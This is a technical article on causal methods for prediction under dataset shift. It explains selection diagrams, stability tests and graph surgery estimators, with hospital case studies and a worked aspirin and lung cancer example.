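# Interventional and counterfactual predictors for use when no stable conditional distribution exists

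## Causal graphs and predictors that must work in new environments

Interventional and counterfactual predictors are statistical models designed to keep working in places whose data differ from the training data. They estimate an unknown label, T, from known features. For example, a hospital might want to estimate whether a patient has lung cancer (T) from the patient's symptoms and current drugs. These predictors differ from other predictive models in using causal knowledge, meaning an explicit account of which variables cause which and which causal processes may change from one place to the next.

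Dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution of features and label (the probability of every combination of their values) differs between the source environment, which supplies the training data, and the deployment environment, where people use the predictor. Ordinary testing does not reveal the shift because developers usually fit the model on one random part of a dataset and measure its error on the rest, which comes from the same environment.

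### Two cases from hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on X-rays from a network of Indiana hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The model trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

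Much of that 0.931 AUC came from information unrelated to the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame. Within Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer than those on the wards, and their images were archived with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments.

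The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 estimate is imprecise, and two of the study's five comparisons showed no significant drop in performance outside the training hospitals. Zech and colleagues obtained more persuasive evidence by resampling the training data to control the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

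Newer models may still have this problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found signs that a medical model trained on both images and text still responds to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, when the task is to detect the collapsed lung. Their evidence is only suggestive. Of five images they inspected by eye, three were tagged "no drain" but showed one.

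The other case concerns laboratory tests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of test, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order (hour, weekday, gap since the previous test) predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. In 174 types of test, at least one of these improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of the 174 (68%). For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm (91.4%), because doctors order blood tests at 4 am for people they are worried about.

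Agniel and colleagues measured how much a model can gain from something that local staffing and habits determine. They did not test their models at another hospital, so they did not observe a failure, but they warned that a survival model of this kind might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

### Adjusting afterwards or preparing beforehand

Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, divide remedies for dataset shift into reactive and proactive methods. A reactive method uses data from the deployment environment, typically features without labels. One common reactive method reweights the training examples. If patients over 70 make up a tenth of the source data and a third of the patients at the new hospital, each source patient over 70 counts a little over three times as much in the fitting.

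That works when the target environment is known and its records are available. A company that sells a diagnostic tool to hundreds of hospitals has no such records from most of them, and no hospital can supply next year's records. A proactive method has to choose the predictor beforehand, using only source data.

Ensuring that a predictor works in new environments requires some assumption about how the environments differ. *Causality matters in medical imaging* states that if nothing at all is known about the differences, learning from the training set is pointless, because performance elsewhere can be arbitrarily bad. Some proactive methods assume a limit on the size of the change. Others use datasets from many environments to look for a relation that holds in all of them. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022)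 notes that this second approach needs no expert to say what will change, but gives no guarantee about any particular change, such as a new make of scanner. With interventional and counterfactual predictors, the user names the processes that may change, and the guarantee covers changes of any size in those processes but in no others.

### Causal graphs and mechanisms

Naming the processes requires a causal graph. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use a small example about aspirin. The task is to diagnose lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K) causes lung cancer. It also causes heart disease, and for that reason doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The records do not contain K. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause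 to its effect:

K → T, K → A, T → C, A → C

A variable's direct causes are called its parents, and the arrows may not form a loop. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, often a stronger one than including it. For example, leaving out the arrow from A to T means assuming that aspirin neither causes nor prevents lung cancer.

The process that generates one variable from its parents is that variable's mechanism, written P(variable | its parents). Multiplied together, the mechanisms give the joint distribution:

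P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A)

The same distribution can be split in many other ways, such as P(A, C) · P(T | A, C) for the recorded variables. The causal split is special because each factor corresponds to a separate process in the world, and one process can change while the others stay the same. If a hospital adopts a new guideline on aspirin, P(A | K) changes but the way tumours cause pain does not. In the non-causal split, the same guideline would generally change both factors.

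Smoking is a hidden confounder here, an unrecorded common cause of two variables. Analysts often leave such a variable out of the drawing and put a two-headed arrow, T ↔ A, in its place. They do not need to know what the confounder is to draw one. The price of not recording K is that the data reveal only a sum over its values,

P(T, A, C) = Σ_K P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A),

in which the prescribing habits of doctors and the effect of smoking on cancer are mixed together.

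The graph that Subbaswamy and colleagues drew for the X-ray case in 2022 has the same structure as the one for the aspirin example. The department that a patient visits, which is missing from the data, is linked to both the risk of pneumonia and the style of the image. Department corresponds to smoking in the aspirin example, image style to aspirin, and the X-ray itself to chest pain.

### Active paths

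A predictor uses any statistical dependence between the features and the label, whatever its origin. In a causal graph, dependence runs along paths. A path is a sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way each arrow points. It is active if the variables at its ends remain dependent along it, given the variables the analyst conditions on (treats as known). Whether a path is active depends on the pattern of arrows at each variable in between, and there are only three patterns.

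In a *chain*, such as K → T → C, the path is active unless the analyst conditions on the middle variable. For example, smokers have more chest pain because they have more lung cancer. Once the analyst knows whether a patient has cancer, also knowing whether the patient smokes doesn't help predict pain along this path.

In the graph T ← K → A, K is a *common cause* of T and A. Smoking, for example, makes both aspirin use and lung cancer more likely, so aspirin users have more lung cancer than other people even though aspirin does not cause it. Conditioning on the common cause blocks this path, so among smokers alone it no longer links aspirin to cancer.

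In a *common effect*, T → C ← A, the path between T and A is blocked by default. Conditioning on C, or on anything C causes, makes the path active, so the two independent causes become dependent. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. If a witness reports that at least one coin came up tails, and the first shows heads, the second must show tails. Similarly, chest pain in a patient who has taken aspirin gives more reason to suspect a serious cause than the same pain in a patient who hasn't.

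A longer path is active only if no variable along it blocks it. If no active path joins two variables, they are d-separated, and therefore independent given the variables the analyst has conditioned on.

An ordinary predictor P(T | features) conditions on all its features. This can remove dependence between variables, but it can also create dependence between the causes of a common effect. Adding a feature can therefore do harm, even when the feature is accurate and relevant.

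### Selection diagrams and the test of stability

Pearl and Bareinboim devised the selection diagram for the related problem of applying an experimental result from one population to another. The diagram takes the causal graph that the environments share and adds an S node pointing at each variable whose mechanism might differ between them. S is unmeasured and its value represents the environment, so moving from one hospital to another amounts to changing S. A variable with an S node pointing at it is mutable, and in the version that Subbaswamy and colleagues adopted for prediction in 2019, its mechanism may differ arbitrarily. Leaving the S node off a variable means assuming that its mechanism is the same in every environment.

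The aspirin example has one such node, S → A, because doctors' prescribing habits vary from hospital to hospital, while the effects of tumours and aspirin on pain do not.

A conditional distribution P(T | Z), where Z is a set of features, is stable if it is the same function in every environment the diagram allows. This holds if conditioning on Z leaves no active path between T and any S node, so that P(T | Z) = P(T | Z, S). A stable predictor's error can still vary between environments, for example by being higher at a hospital with harder cases.

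The obvious model, P(T | A, C), fails the test because conditioning on A activates the path S → A ← K → T. Aspirin use is a common effect of the environment and smoking, and the model cannot condition on K to block the path because the records don't include it. Where doctors give aspirin mainly to smokers, aspirin use is evidence of smoking and hence of cancer, but it is evidence of neither where they prescribe it without regard to smoking. A model fitted at the first kind of hospital will therefore tend to overstate the risk of aspirin users at the second. If the records had included smoking, P(T | A, C, K) would have passed, since conditioning on K blocks the path. Without K, the only set of recorded features that passes is the empty set.

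### Setting a variable instead of observing it

Conditioning on A treats a patient's aspirin use as a clue to whatever led to it. The alternative is to reason as if someone had set A from outside. The notation is do(A = a), and its definition has two matching halves. In the factorization, delete the factor that generates A and write a wherever A appears in the others:

P(K, T, C | do(A = a)) = P(K) · P(T | K) · P(C | T, a)

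Intervening on A deletes every arrow into A from the graph, here K → A and S → A. The arrow A → C stays, because aspirin relieves pain however the patient came to take it. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, in deterministic models, replacing a variable's mechanism with a constant removes exactly the same dependencies as deleting its incoming arrows.

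One of Makhija's examples also shows how setting a variable differs from observing it. The example has three variables, where the second equals the first plus some noise and the third is twice the second. Setting the second to 7 makes the third 14 and leaves the first unchanged. Observing that the second is 7 also implies that the third is 14, but it gives information about the first too. Likewise, learning that a patient takes aspirin is evidence that the patient smokes, but setting the patient's aspirin use from outside is not.

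Once S → A is removed, S has no edge to any other variable, so a distribution built from the remaining factors is the same at every hospital. This distribution still includes aspirin's effect on pain but no longer treats aspirin use as evidence of smoking. Because the remaining factors involve the unrecorded K, the distribution may not be identifiable, meaning computable from the available data.

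The intervention is hypothetical. Subbaswamy and colleagues set A to the value each patient already has, so a patient on aspirin stays on aspirin. The predictor takes the patient's aspirin use as an input, and only the calculation treats it as though it had been assigned from outside.

### What the user supplies

Besides data, these methods usually need a causal graph that includes hidden confounders and a list of the mechanisms that may change. Subbaswamy and colleagues noted in 2022 that some newer methods learn the graph from data instead, and that one of these also learns from several datasets which changes have occurred, then lets the user choose which to guard against. But data alone generally cannot determine either input. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, investigators have measured a treatment's effect in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York. Language skills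 differ between the cities. They don't affect the outcome, but they are a proxy for age, which does affect it and was not recorded in either city. If the two populations are equally old and New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need correcting. The recorded data fit both explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge of the cities.

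The guarantee of stability does not cover changes in mechanisms that the user leaves off the list. Listing every mechanism does not solve this, because the environments then have nothing in common and the source data carry no information about deployment.

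## Testing whether any stable conditional distribution exists

Interventional and counterfactual predictors need stronger assumptions than ordinary ones, so it is worth checking first whether ordinary conditioning is enough. The check uses only the selection diagram and no data:

1. Draw the causal graph, including hidden confounders, and point an S node at each mutable variable.
2. List every subset of the recorded features, including the empty set.
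3. For each subset Z, look for an active path between T and any S node, given Z. If there is none, P(T | Z) is stable.
4. If a subset that predicts well passes, fit P(T | Z) to the source data by any standard method and stop.

When a subset Z fails the test, the graph allows P(T | Z) to change between environments. P(T | Z) may still be the same in two particular hospitals, for instance because their doctors happen to prescribe alike.

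Adding or dropping features one at a time is not a safe way to shorten the list, because conditioning on a feature can open a path or block one. In the aspirin example, adding A to the empty set destroys stability, and adding smoking to {A, C} would restore it.

With 20 features there are over a million subsets, but the analyst only has to test one. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor, 2018) proves that if any set of recorded variables separates two nodes, so does the set of all recorded variables that are direct or indirect causes of either node. Nothing in the graph causes S, so if the set of T's recorded causes doesn't separate S from T, no other set of recorded variables does.

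The result also applies when the analyst requires a particular feature, in which case the set to test also includes that feature and its recorded causes. In the aspirin example, T has no recorded causes, so the first check is on the empty set, which passes. Requiring A gives {A}, which fails, and requiring C gives {A, C}, because aspirin affects pain, which also fails. So no stable conditional distribution can use either feature. For 20 features, the whole procedure takes 21 checks, and the time for each grows in proportion to the size of the graph. The R package DAGitty implements these algorithms.

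### When a subset passes

A stable conditional is attractive because source data are always enough to estimate it. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, also proved that predicting from a stable subset Z gives the smallest worst-case squared error over all distributions that share the same P(T | Z). But each subset has its own family of such distributions. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) points out that the theorem therefore doesn't determine which subset to use when several pass the stability test. A common rule is to choose the one with the lowest error on held-out source data. The same paper gives an example in which every variable is recorded, yet a rule of this kind picks a predictor with a higher worst-case error than another stable subset would give.

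A subset of features can also pass the test and be nearly useless for prediction. Subbaswamy and Saria describe a hospital that screens for meningitis using age, chronic conditions, treatments and blood pressure. Smoking, which isn't recorded, raises the risk of both meningitis and chronic heart disease, and its link to heart disease varies between hospitals. Their procedure for removing unstable features keeps only age. It removes blood pressure, even though meningitis directly lowers it, because treatments and chronic conditions also affect it. In such cases it makes sense to move on to the other kinds of predictor even though a non-empty subset has passed.

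### A mutable feature that shares a hidden confounder with the label

The aspirin example belongs here, and some invented numbers show how badly an unstable conditional can fail. Half of the patients smoke, so P(K=1) = 0.5. Lung cancer is present in 70% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. At the source hospital, 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers take aspirin. At the deployment hospital these two figures are reversed, perhaps because its doctors worry about bleeding in smokers. The probability of chest pain is the same at both hospitals:

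| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| No cancer | 0.2 | 0.05 |

To find the probability of cancer for a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, start with the share of source patients who have cancer and take aspirin, summing over smokers and non-smokers:

P(T=1, A=1) = 0.5 · 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.32

The share who take aspirin and don't have cancer is

P(T=0, A=1) = 0.5 · 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18

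Multiplying each by the matching probability of pain gives 0.32 · 0.4 = 0.128 and 0.18 · 0.05 = 0.009. Hence

P(T=1 | A=1, C=1) = 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.009) = 0.934

At the deployment hospital the two shares are 0.08 and 0.42, and the same steps give 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.021) = 0.604. The other conditionals follow in the same way:

| Known about the patient | P(T=1), source | P(T=1), deployment |
|---|---|---|
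| Nothing | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Aspirin | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| No aspirin | 0.160 | 0.640 |
| Chest pain | 0.674 | 0.835 |
| Chest pain, aspirin | 0.934 | 0.604 |
| Chest pain, no aspirin | 0.432 | 0.877 |

Among patients with chest pain, those on aspirin are at higher risk than those not on aspirin in the source data, but at lower risk in deployment. A model fitted at the source hospital would therefore rank the two groups' risks in the wrong order in deployment.

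Leaving aspirin out of the model doesn't solve the problem. Chest pain is a common effect of aspirin and cancer, so conditioning on it opens the path S → A → C ← T. It also opens the path through smoking, S → A ← K → T, because pain is a descendant of A (a variable that A affects). As a result, the probability for patients with chest pain rises from 0.674 to 0.835 in the table. Only the first row is the same at both hospitals.

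The change comes entirely from the mix of smokers and non-smokers. Of the patients with chest pain who take aspirin, 97% smoke at the source hospital and 28% at the deployment hospital. Within each group the risk of cancer is constant. For smokers it is

P(T=1 | A=1, C=1, K=1) = (0.7 · 0.4) / (0.7 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.05) = 0.949

and for non-smokers 0.471. For patients with pain who don't take aspirin, the figures are 0.903 and 0.308. The prescribing rate P(A | K) multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so it cancels.

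Recording smoking therefore makes the ordinary predictor stable, provided that the deployment hospital records it too. A rough proxy would not be enough, because conditioning on an effect of smoking only partly blocks the path through smoking. In Subbaswamy and Saria's linear simulation of a similar graph, a regression that included the confounder had the same error however strongly the confounder affected treatment in the test data. When the regression omitted the confounder, its error appeared to grow with the square of the change in that effect.

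Collecting data on more patients from the source hospital would not make up for the missing variable. The exact source probability is already 0.934, so a larger sample or a more flexible model would only bring the estimate closer to that number. The source data also don't show how doctors elsewhere prescribe. Even knowing the prescribing habits of every hospital would not produce one predictor that is right everywhere, because the correct answer for a patient with A=1 and C=1 differs between hospitals, and a function of A and C can return only one number for that patient.

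### A label whose own mechanism changes

If S points directly at T, there is no variable in between to condition on, so no subset gives a stable conditional distribution. This includes the empty set, because P(T) itself can change.

The simplest case is label shift, in which the label causes the features and only the label's prevalence differs between environments. Take two groups of patients who don't use aspirin, both with the pain probabilities above (0.8 with cancer, 0.2 without). If half of the first group has cancer, a patient in that group with chest pain has an 80% chance of cancer. If a tenth of the second group has cancer, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%.

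A mutable variable that is missing from the records can have the same effect. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that predicted death from pneumonia using data on hospitalized patients. In those data, patients with asthma were less likely to die because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The original study was meant for deciding which patients to admit, and those patients have not yet had intensive care. A model that rates asthma as low risk is therefore dangerous for deciding admissions.

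Here the mutable mechanism is the policy for admission to intensive care. The data don't show who received intensive care, so the path from S through intensive care to death stays active whatever the analyst conditions on. If the data recorded intensive care, the analyst could block the path by conditioning on it. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' graph, the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care is stable. An analyst who suspects that the label's mechanism is mutable should therefore ask whether the change acts through a cause that the hospital could record.

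### A mutable cause of the label that shares a hidden confounder with it

Suppose doctors prescribe a drug M that lowers blood pressure Z, which in turn affects the risk of a stroke T. Frail patients are more likely to have a stroke and less likely to get the drug, but the records don't include frailty. Prescribing varies between hospitals. If the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure, and frailty does not affect blood pressure, the graph is

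S → M → Z → T, with M ↔ T

Subbaswamy and colleagues show that no subset of the features is stable in this graph. Conditioning on nothing leaves the chain from S to T active, because a hospital that prescribes more of the drug has fewer strokes. Conditioning on M blocks the chain but opens S → M ↔ T, since M is a common effect of the hospital's policy and frailty. Conditioning on Z does the same because Z is a descendant of M. The set {M, Z} is also unstable. The shortcut requires checking only this last set, because M and Z are the recorded causes of T.

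In the aspirin example, the analyst could fall back on the overall rate of cancer, which was 40% at both hospitals. Here the overall rate of strokes changes with the prescribing policy, so the analyst doesn't have that fallback. Recording frailty would again fix the problem.

A stable predictor may still exist even if the records can't be improved. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that every stable conditional distribution can also be written as an interventional distribution, but the reverse is not true. In the graph above, no conditional distribution is stable, but there is a stable interventional distribution that can be computed from the source data.

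### Selection into the training data

The way patients enter a dataset can create a dependence that does not exist in the wider population. In another version of the meningitis example from Subbaswamy and Saria, a local clinic looks after people with chronic heart disease. People who take beta blockers (drugs that lower blood pressure) and don't have meningitis therefore rarely come to the hospital. Both treatment and meningitis affect whether a person is in the data:

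treatment → inclusion ← meningitis

The training data contain only people who were included, so the analyst conditions on inclusion, a common effect, without choosing to. No choice of features can undo this conditioning.

Subbaswamy and Saria deliberately introduced this kind of bias into the records of 27,633 hospital patients, where the task was to detect a form of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They randomly removed nine in ten of the treated patients who did not have sepsis from the training data. This multiplied the odds of sepsis among treated patients by about ten and left the odds among untreated patients unchanged. A logistic regression on all the features had an AUC of 0.98 on data with the same bias and 0.95 on data without it. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare, fell from 0.45 to 0.24. This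 measure also depends on prevalence, so part of the fall is due to sepsis being rarer in the unbiased data (1.4%, against 2%).

The difference in prevalence also means that the empty set is not strictly stable. Dropping treatment and blood pressure from the meningitis model removes the misleading link between treatment and disease, but if the disease affects who enters the data, its rate in the training data will be wrong for other places. If inclusion depended on treatment alone, conditioning on treatment would be enough.

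### Searching several datasets for a stable subset

Methods that search several datasets for a stable relation do not need the graph. For each subset of variables, the method from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues fits a linear regression to the pooled data and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in every dataset. It returns the passing subset with the lowest error on held-out data.

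This can work well when a stable subset exists. In Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' own simulations, the recorded causes of the label formed a stable subset. With more than four training datasets, the search recovered a stable subset and predicted new datasets better than a regression on all the features. But the method assumes that some subset is stable across the training datasets and will remain stable in deployment, and the assumption about deployment cannot be tested with training data. The method also cannot exclude features that do not shift between the training datasets.

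Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a linear version of the aspirin graph. They generated 1,000 patients in each of ten source environments, which differed in how strongly smoking affected aspirin use, and repeated the simulation 500 times. The only correct answer was the empty set. In 70% of the runs the method chose all the features, making it equivalent to an ordinary regression. The full set normally has the lowest error in the source environments, so the method selects it whenever the statistical test fails to detect that it is unstable.

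In a second simulation, the label's own mechanism was mutable. The method chose all the features in 60% of the runs and usually chose the empty set in the rest, though neither set is stable. A more sensitive test might have rejected the full set more often, but it could not have found a useful stable subset in either simulation, because the graph does not contain one.

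## Building a graph surgery estimator

If no useful conditional distribution is stable, an analyst can predict from an interventional distribution instead. In 2019, Subbaswamy and colleagues published a procedure for finding one. Given a selection diagram and source data, it either returns a formula the analyst can fit to those data or reports failure. They named the resulting predictor a graph surgery estimator because treating the mutable variables as set from outside amounts to cutting the arrows into them.

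### Redrawing the graph without hidden variables

An analyst can only set or condition on recorded variables, so the procedure starts by removing the hidden ones from the graph. Two rules determine the edges of the new graph. It has an arrow from one variable to another if the old graph has a directed path between them on which every intermediate variable is hidden. It has a two-headed arrow between them if a hidden variable affects both, either directly or through other hidden variables. In the aspirin example, smoking disappears and leaves a two-headed arrow:

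S → A, T ↔ A, T → C, A → C

The first rule also applies to paths that start at S. Every recorded variable with an arrow from S in the new graph belongs to the mutable set, M. In the aspirin example, M contains only A.

The new graph can have more mutable variables than the analyst intended. If the share of smokers varied between hospitals, S would point at K in the original graph. In the new graph, S would point at both T and A, so the label would count as mutable even though smoking causes cancer in the same way everywhere. Similarly, in the model of death from pneumonia, S → intensive care → death becomes S → death.

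### Why setting every mutable variable gives stability

The intervention do(M) deletes every arrow into a member of M. No arrow points at an S node, and every arrow out of one ends in M by definition, so the deletion leaves S with no edges and therefore no path to T or any other variable. The distribution of the remaining variables under do(M) is then the same for every value of S, and so in every environment.

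The same is true of any conditional distribution derived from it, such as P(T | Z, do(M)), where Z is a set of features outside M. It also remains true if the analyst sets other variables besides M, since that only deletes more arrows. As Makhija notes, which arrows disappear depends only on which variables are set, not on their values, so the same proof covers patients who take aspirin and patients who don't.

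But a stable distribution may not be identifiable, so the rest of the procedure looks for a version of P(T | Z, do(M)) that is.

### From a causal query to a formula

The procedure considers P(T | Z, do(M)) for every subset Z of the features outside M. It can't simply use all of them, because conditioning on a variable can make an interventional distribution identifiable or unidentifiable (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012, *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*). Suppose arthritis, which is also missing from the records, leads to both chest pain and aspirin use. P(T | do(A)) is still the overall cancer rate, but P(T | C, do(A)) is no longer identifiable, because the data can't separate aspirin's effect on pain from that of arthritis.

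The next step is to remove as much of the conditioning as possible, using a rule for exchanging observation and intervention. Observing a variable and setting it are equivalent if the variable's causes offer no further information about T:

P(T | z, w, do(x)) = P(T | w, do(x, z))

To check whether the rule applies, the analyst deletes the arrows into x and the arrows out of z. If z and T are then d-separated given w and x, z can move from the observed variables to the set variables. This requires that no back-door path from z to T, meaning one that begins with an arrow into z, is active.

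The procedure moves variables in this way until no more can move. Shpitser and Pearl proved that the order makes no difference, because there is a single largest set of movable variables. If W is the set of features still on the observed side and X is everything on the set side, the query becomes

P(T | W, do(X)) = P(T, W | do(X)) / Σ_T P(T, W | do(X))

They also proved that, once all the movable variables have moved, the left-hand side is identifiable exactly when the numerator on the right is. An analyst who skips the exchange can therefore miss a usable predictor. For example, in the graph M → D → T with a hidden confounder M ↔ D, P(T, D | do(M)) is not identifiable, because we can't separate M's effect on D from the confounder's using the data. But D has no back-door path to T once M is set, so D can move. The query becomes P(T | do(M, D)), which equals P(T | D), an ordinary regression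 on D.

An identification algorithm then takes the numerator and returns a formula made of ordinary probabilities, or reports that none exists. Dividing the formula by its sum over T makes the probabilities add to 1. The analyst can estimate the terms with any standard statistical method. The procedure repeats these steps for every Z and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss on held-out source data.

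Every candidate is stable, so choosing the one with the lowest source loss still gives a stable predictor. But the candidate that performs best at the source hospital may not perform best elsewhere. Liu, Zheng and colleagues treat the choice among stable candidates as a separate problem in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*

### Surgery in the aspirin example

Chest pain is the only feature outside M, so Z is either empty or {C}. If Z is empty, the predictor is P(T | do(A)). Aspirin doesn't affect cancer, so this equals P(T), and the predictor assigns every patient a risk of 0.4.

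With Z = {C}, the exchange rule doesn't apply, because T → C is itself a back-door path from C to T. The procedure therefore needs P(T, C | do(A)). Deleting the factor P(A | K) from the joint distribution and summing over smoking gives

P(T, C | do(A)) = Σ_K P(K) · P(T | K) · P(C | T, A) = P(T) · P(C | T, A)

Smoking drops out because P(C | T, A) does not involve it, and the product of the other two factors, summed over smoking, is P(T). The source data can be used to estimate both remaining terms. P(T) is the share of patients with cancer, and P(C | T, A) is the share with chest pain in each combination of cancer and aspirin use, so the data must contain patients in all four combinations.

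For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the two products are 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 for cancer and 0.6 · 0.05 = 0.03 for no cancer. The estimated risk is

P(T=1 | C=1, do(A=1)) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.03) = 0.842

The same steps give the other surgery estimates, which are identical at both hospitals. The last two columns show the true risk at each hospital, which an ordinary predictor fitted there would estimate.

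| Patient | Surgery estimate | True risk, source | True risk, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, chest pain | 0.842 | 0.934 | 0.604 |
| No aspirin, chest pain | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.877 |
| Aspirin, no chest pain | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.107 |
| No aspirin, no chest pain | 0.143 | 0.045 | 0.308 |

The procedure would select this predictor over always predicting the overall cancer rate of 0.4, because its log loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the true label) at the source hospital is 0.54, compared with 0.67 for the constant prediction.

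The surgery estimator and the ordinary predictor differ in a single factor. As functions of T,

P(T | A, C) ∝ P(T | A) · P(C | T, A)

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor P(T | A) depends on prescribing habits. Surgery replaces it with the overall cancer rate, so aspirin use no longer counts as evidence of smoking.

The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain remain. Chest pain multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 in a patient on aspirin, but by only 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in a patient not on aspirin.

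The estimates are stable, but they aren't correct at either hospital. They would be exactly right at a hospital where aspirin use was unrelated to smoking. At the deployment hospital, they are off by 15 to 24 percentage points, while an ordinary predictor fitted at the source hospital is off by 26 to 44. Both predictors also rank the two groups with chest pain in the wrong order at the deployment hospital.

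Surgery can also discard useful information. In their work on the hierarchy of stable distributions, Subbaswamy and colleagues noted that an intervention deletes every arrow into the variable, even if only one of them represents an influence that changes.

### A label whose own mechanism changes

If S points at T, stability requires setting T as well. But the analyst can't set T and predict it in the same expression, so P(T | Z, do(M)) no longer makes sense. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead calculate the probability of the features with T set to each possible value, then normalise over those values.

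Suppose that the cancer rate among smokers and among non-smokers varies between hospitals, perhaps because of asbestos in local buildings. Cutting the arrows into T removes its link to smoking and leaves T → C ← A. Aspirin then has no back-door path to T, so the exchange rule moves it to the set side. The resulting formula is

P(C | do(T, A)) = P(C | T, A)

The formula is the same whether or not prescribing habits also vary. Normalising gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.889 for a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, and 0.8 for one with chest pain who doesn't. For patients without chest pain, it gives 0.387 with aspirin and 0.2 without.

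By Bayes' rule, this amounts to assuming a flat prior, in which cancer and no cancer are equally likely before the analyst sees the features. The predictor can't use the source hospital's cancer rate because that rate may change. Its outputs are therefore not calibrated, meaning that among patients given a risk of 0.889, the share with cancer may be far from 88.9%. At a hospital where 1% of aspirin users have cancer, the true risk for a patient with aspirin and chest pain would be 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0495), or 7.5%.

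The predictor is more useful for ranking. It puts the four groups in the same order as the surgery estimator that uses the known cancer rate. If a hospital later learns its own cancer rate, it can include it by multiplying the predictor's odds by the odds of cancer. For example, an output of 0.889 corresponds to odds of 8, and a cancer rate of 40% to odds of 2/3. Their product, 5.33, corresponds to a risk of 0.842, which matches the earlier surgery estimate.

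The flat prior can be a bigger problem for a continuous label. Suppose T is the size of a tumour and the severity of pain is C = aT + bA + noise, with normally distributed noise. Normalising the likelihood over T gives a distribution centred on (C − bA)/a. If tumour size has little effect on pain, a is close to zero, so a little noise in the pain score changes the estimate a lot.

This approach also needs at least one recorded effect of the label T. The procedure discards any candidate whose remaining features include no direct effect of T, because the likelihood would then be the same for every value of T. It therefore fails for the pneumonia model, in which no feature is an effect of death.

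Setting the label can also help when its mechanism is not mutable. Consider M → T → Y with a hidden confounder M ↔ T. The data can't separate M's effect on T from the confounder's, so neither P(T | do(M)) nor P(T | Y, do(M)) is identifiable. But P(Y | do(M, T)) equals P(Y | T), which is easy to estimate. The procedure therefore tries each Z both with and without setting the label, and picks the candidate with the lowest loss on held-out data.

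### What the theorems guarantee

Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that the procedure is sound, meaning that any predictor it returns is stable. Every query sets at least the variables in M, so it is stable by the earlier proof, and the identification algorithm only returns a formula that equals the query. The theorem assumes that the selection diagram is correct. Part of the motivation for a later framework, *I-SPEC* (2020), was that earlier graph-based methods require the full causal graph.

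The procedure is also provably complete, meaning that if it fails, no stable surgery estimator exists. This holds because the procedure tries every option with an identification algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists. Other kinds of stable predictor may still exist when it fails, and stronger assumptions about the mechanisms, such as linearity, can make more predictors available.

Their proof that every stable conditional distribution is also a surgery estimator starts from a stable P(T | Z). Let W be the features in Z that are not mutable. A mutable feature in Z can't have an active back-door path to T. If it did, that path and the arrow from S would meet head to head at the feature, and conditioning on the feature would connect S to T. The exchange rule therefore lets the analyst set the mutable features in Z instead of observing them. A similar argument shows that setting the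 mutable variables outside Z changes nothing, which gives

P(T | Z) = P(T | W, do(M))

If the hospitals recorded smoking, for example, P(T | A, C, K) would equal P(T | C, K, do(A)), because both would be proportional to P(T | K) · P(C | T, A). An analyst who uses surgery from the start therefore doesn't lose any stable conditional.

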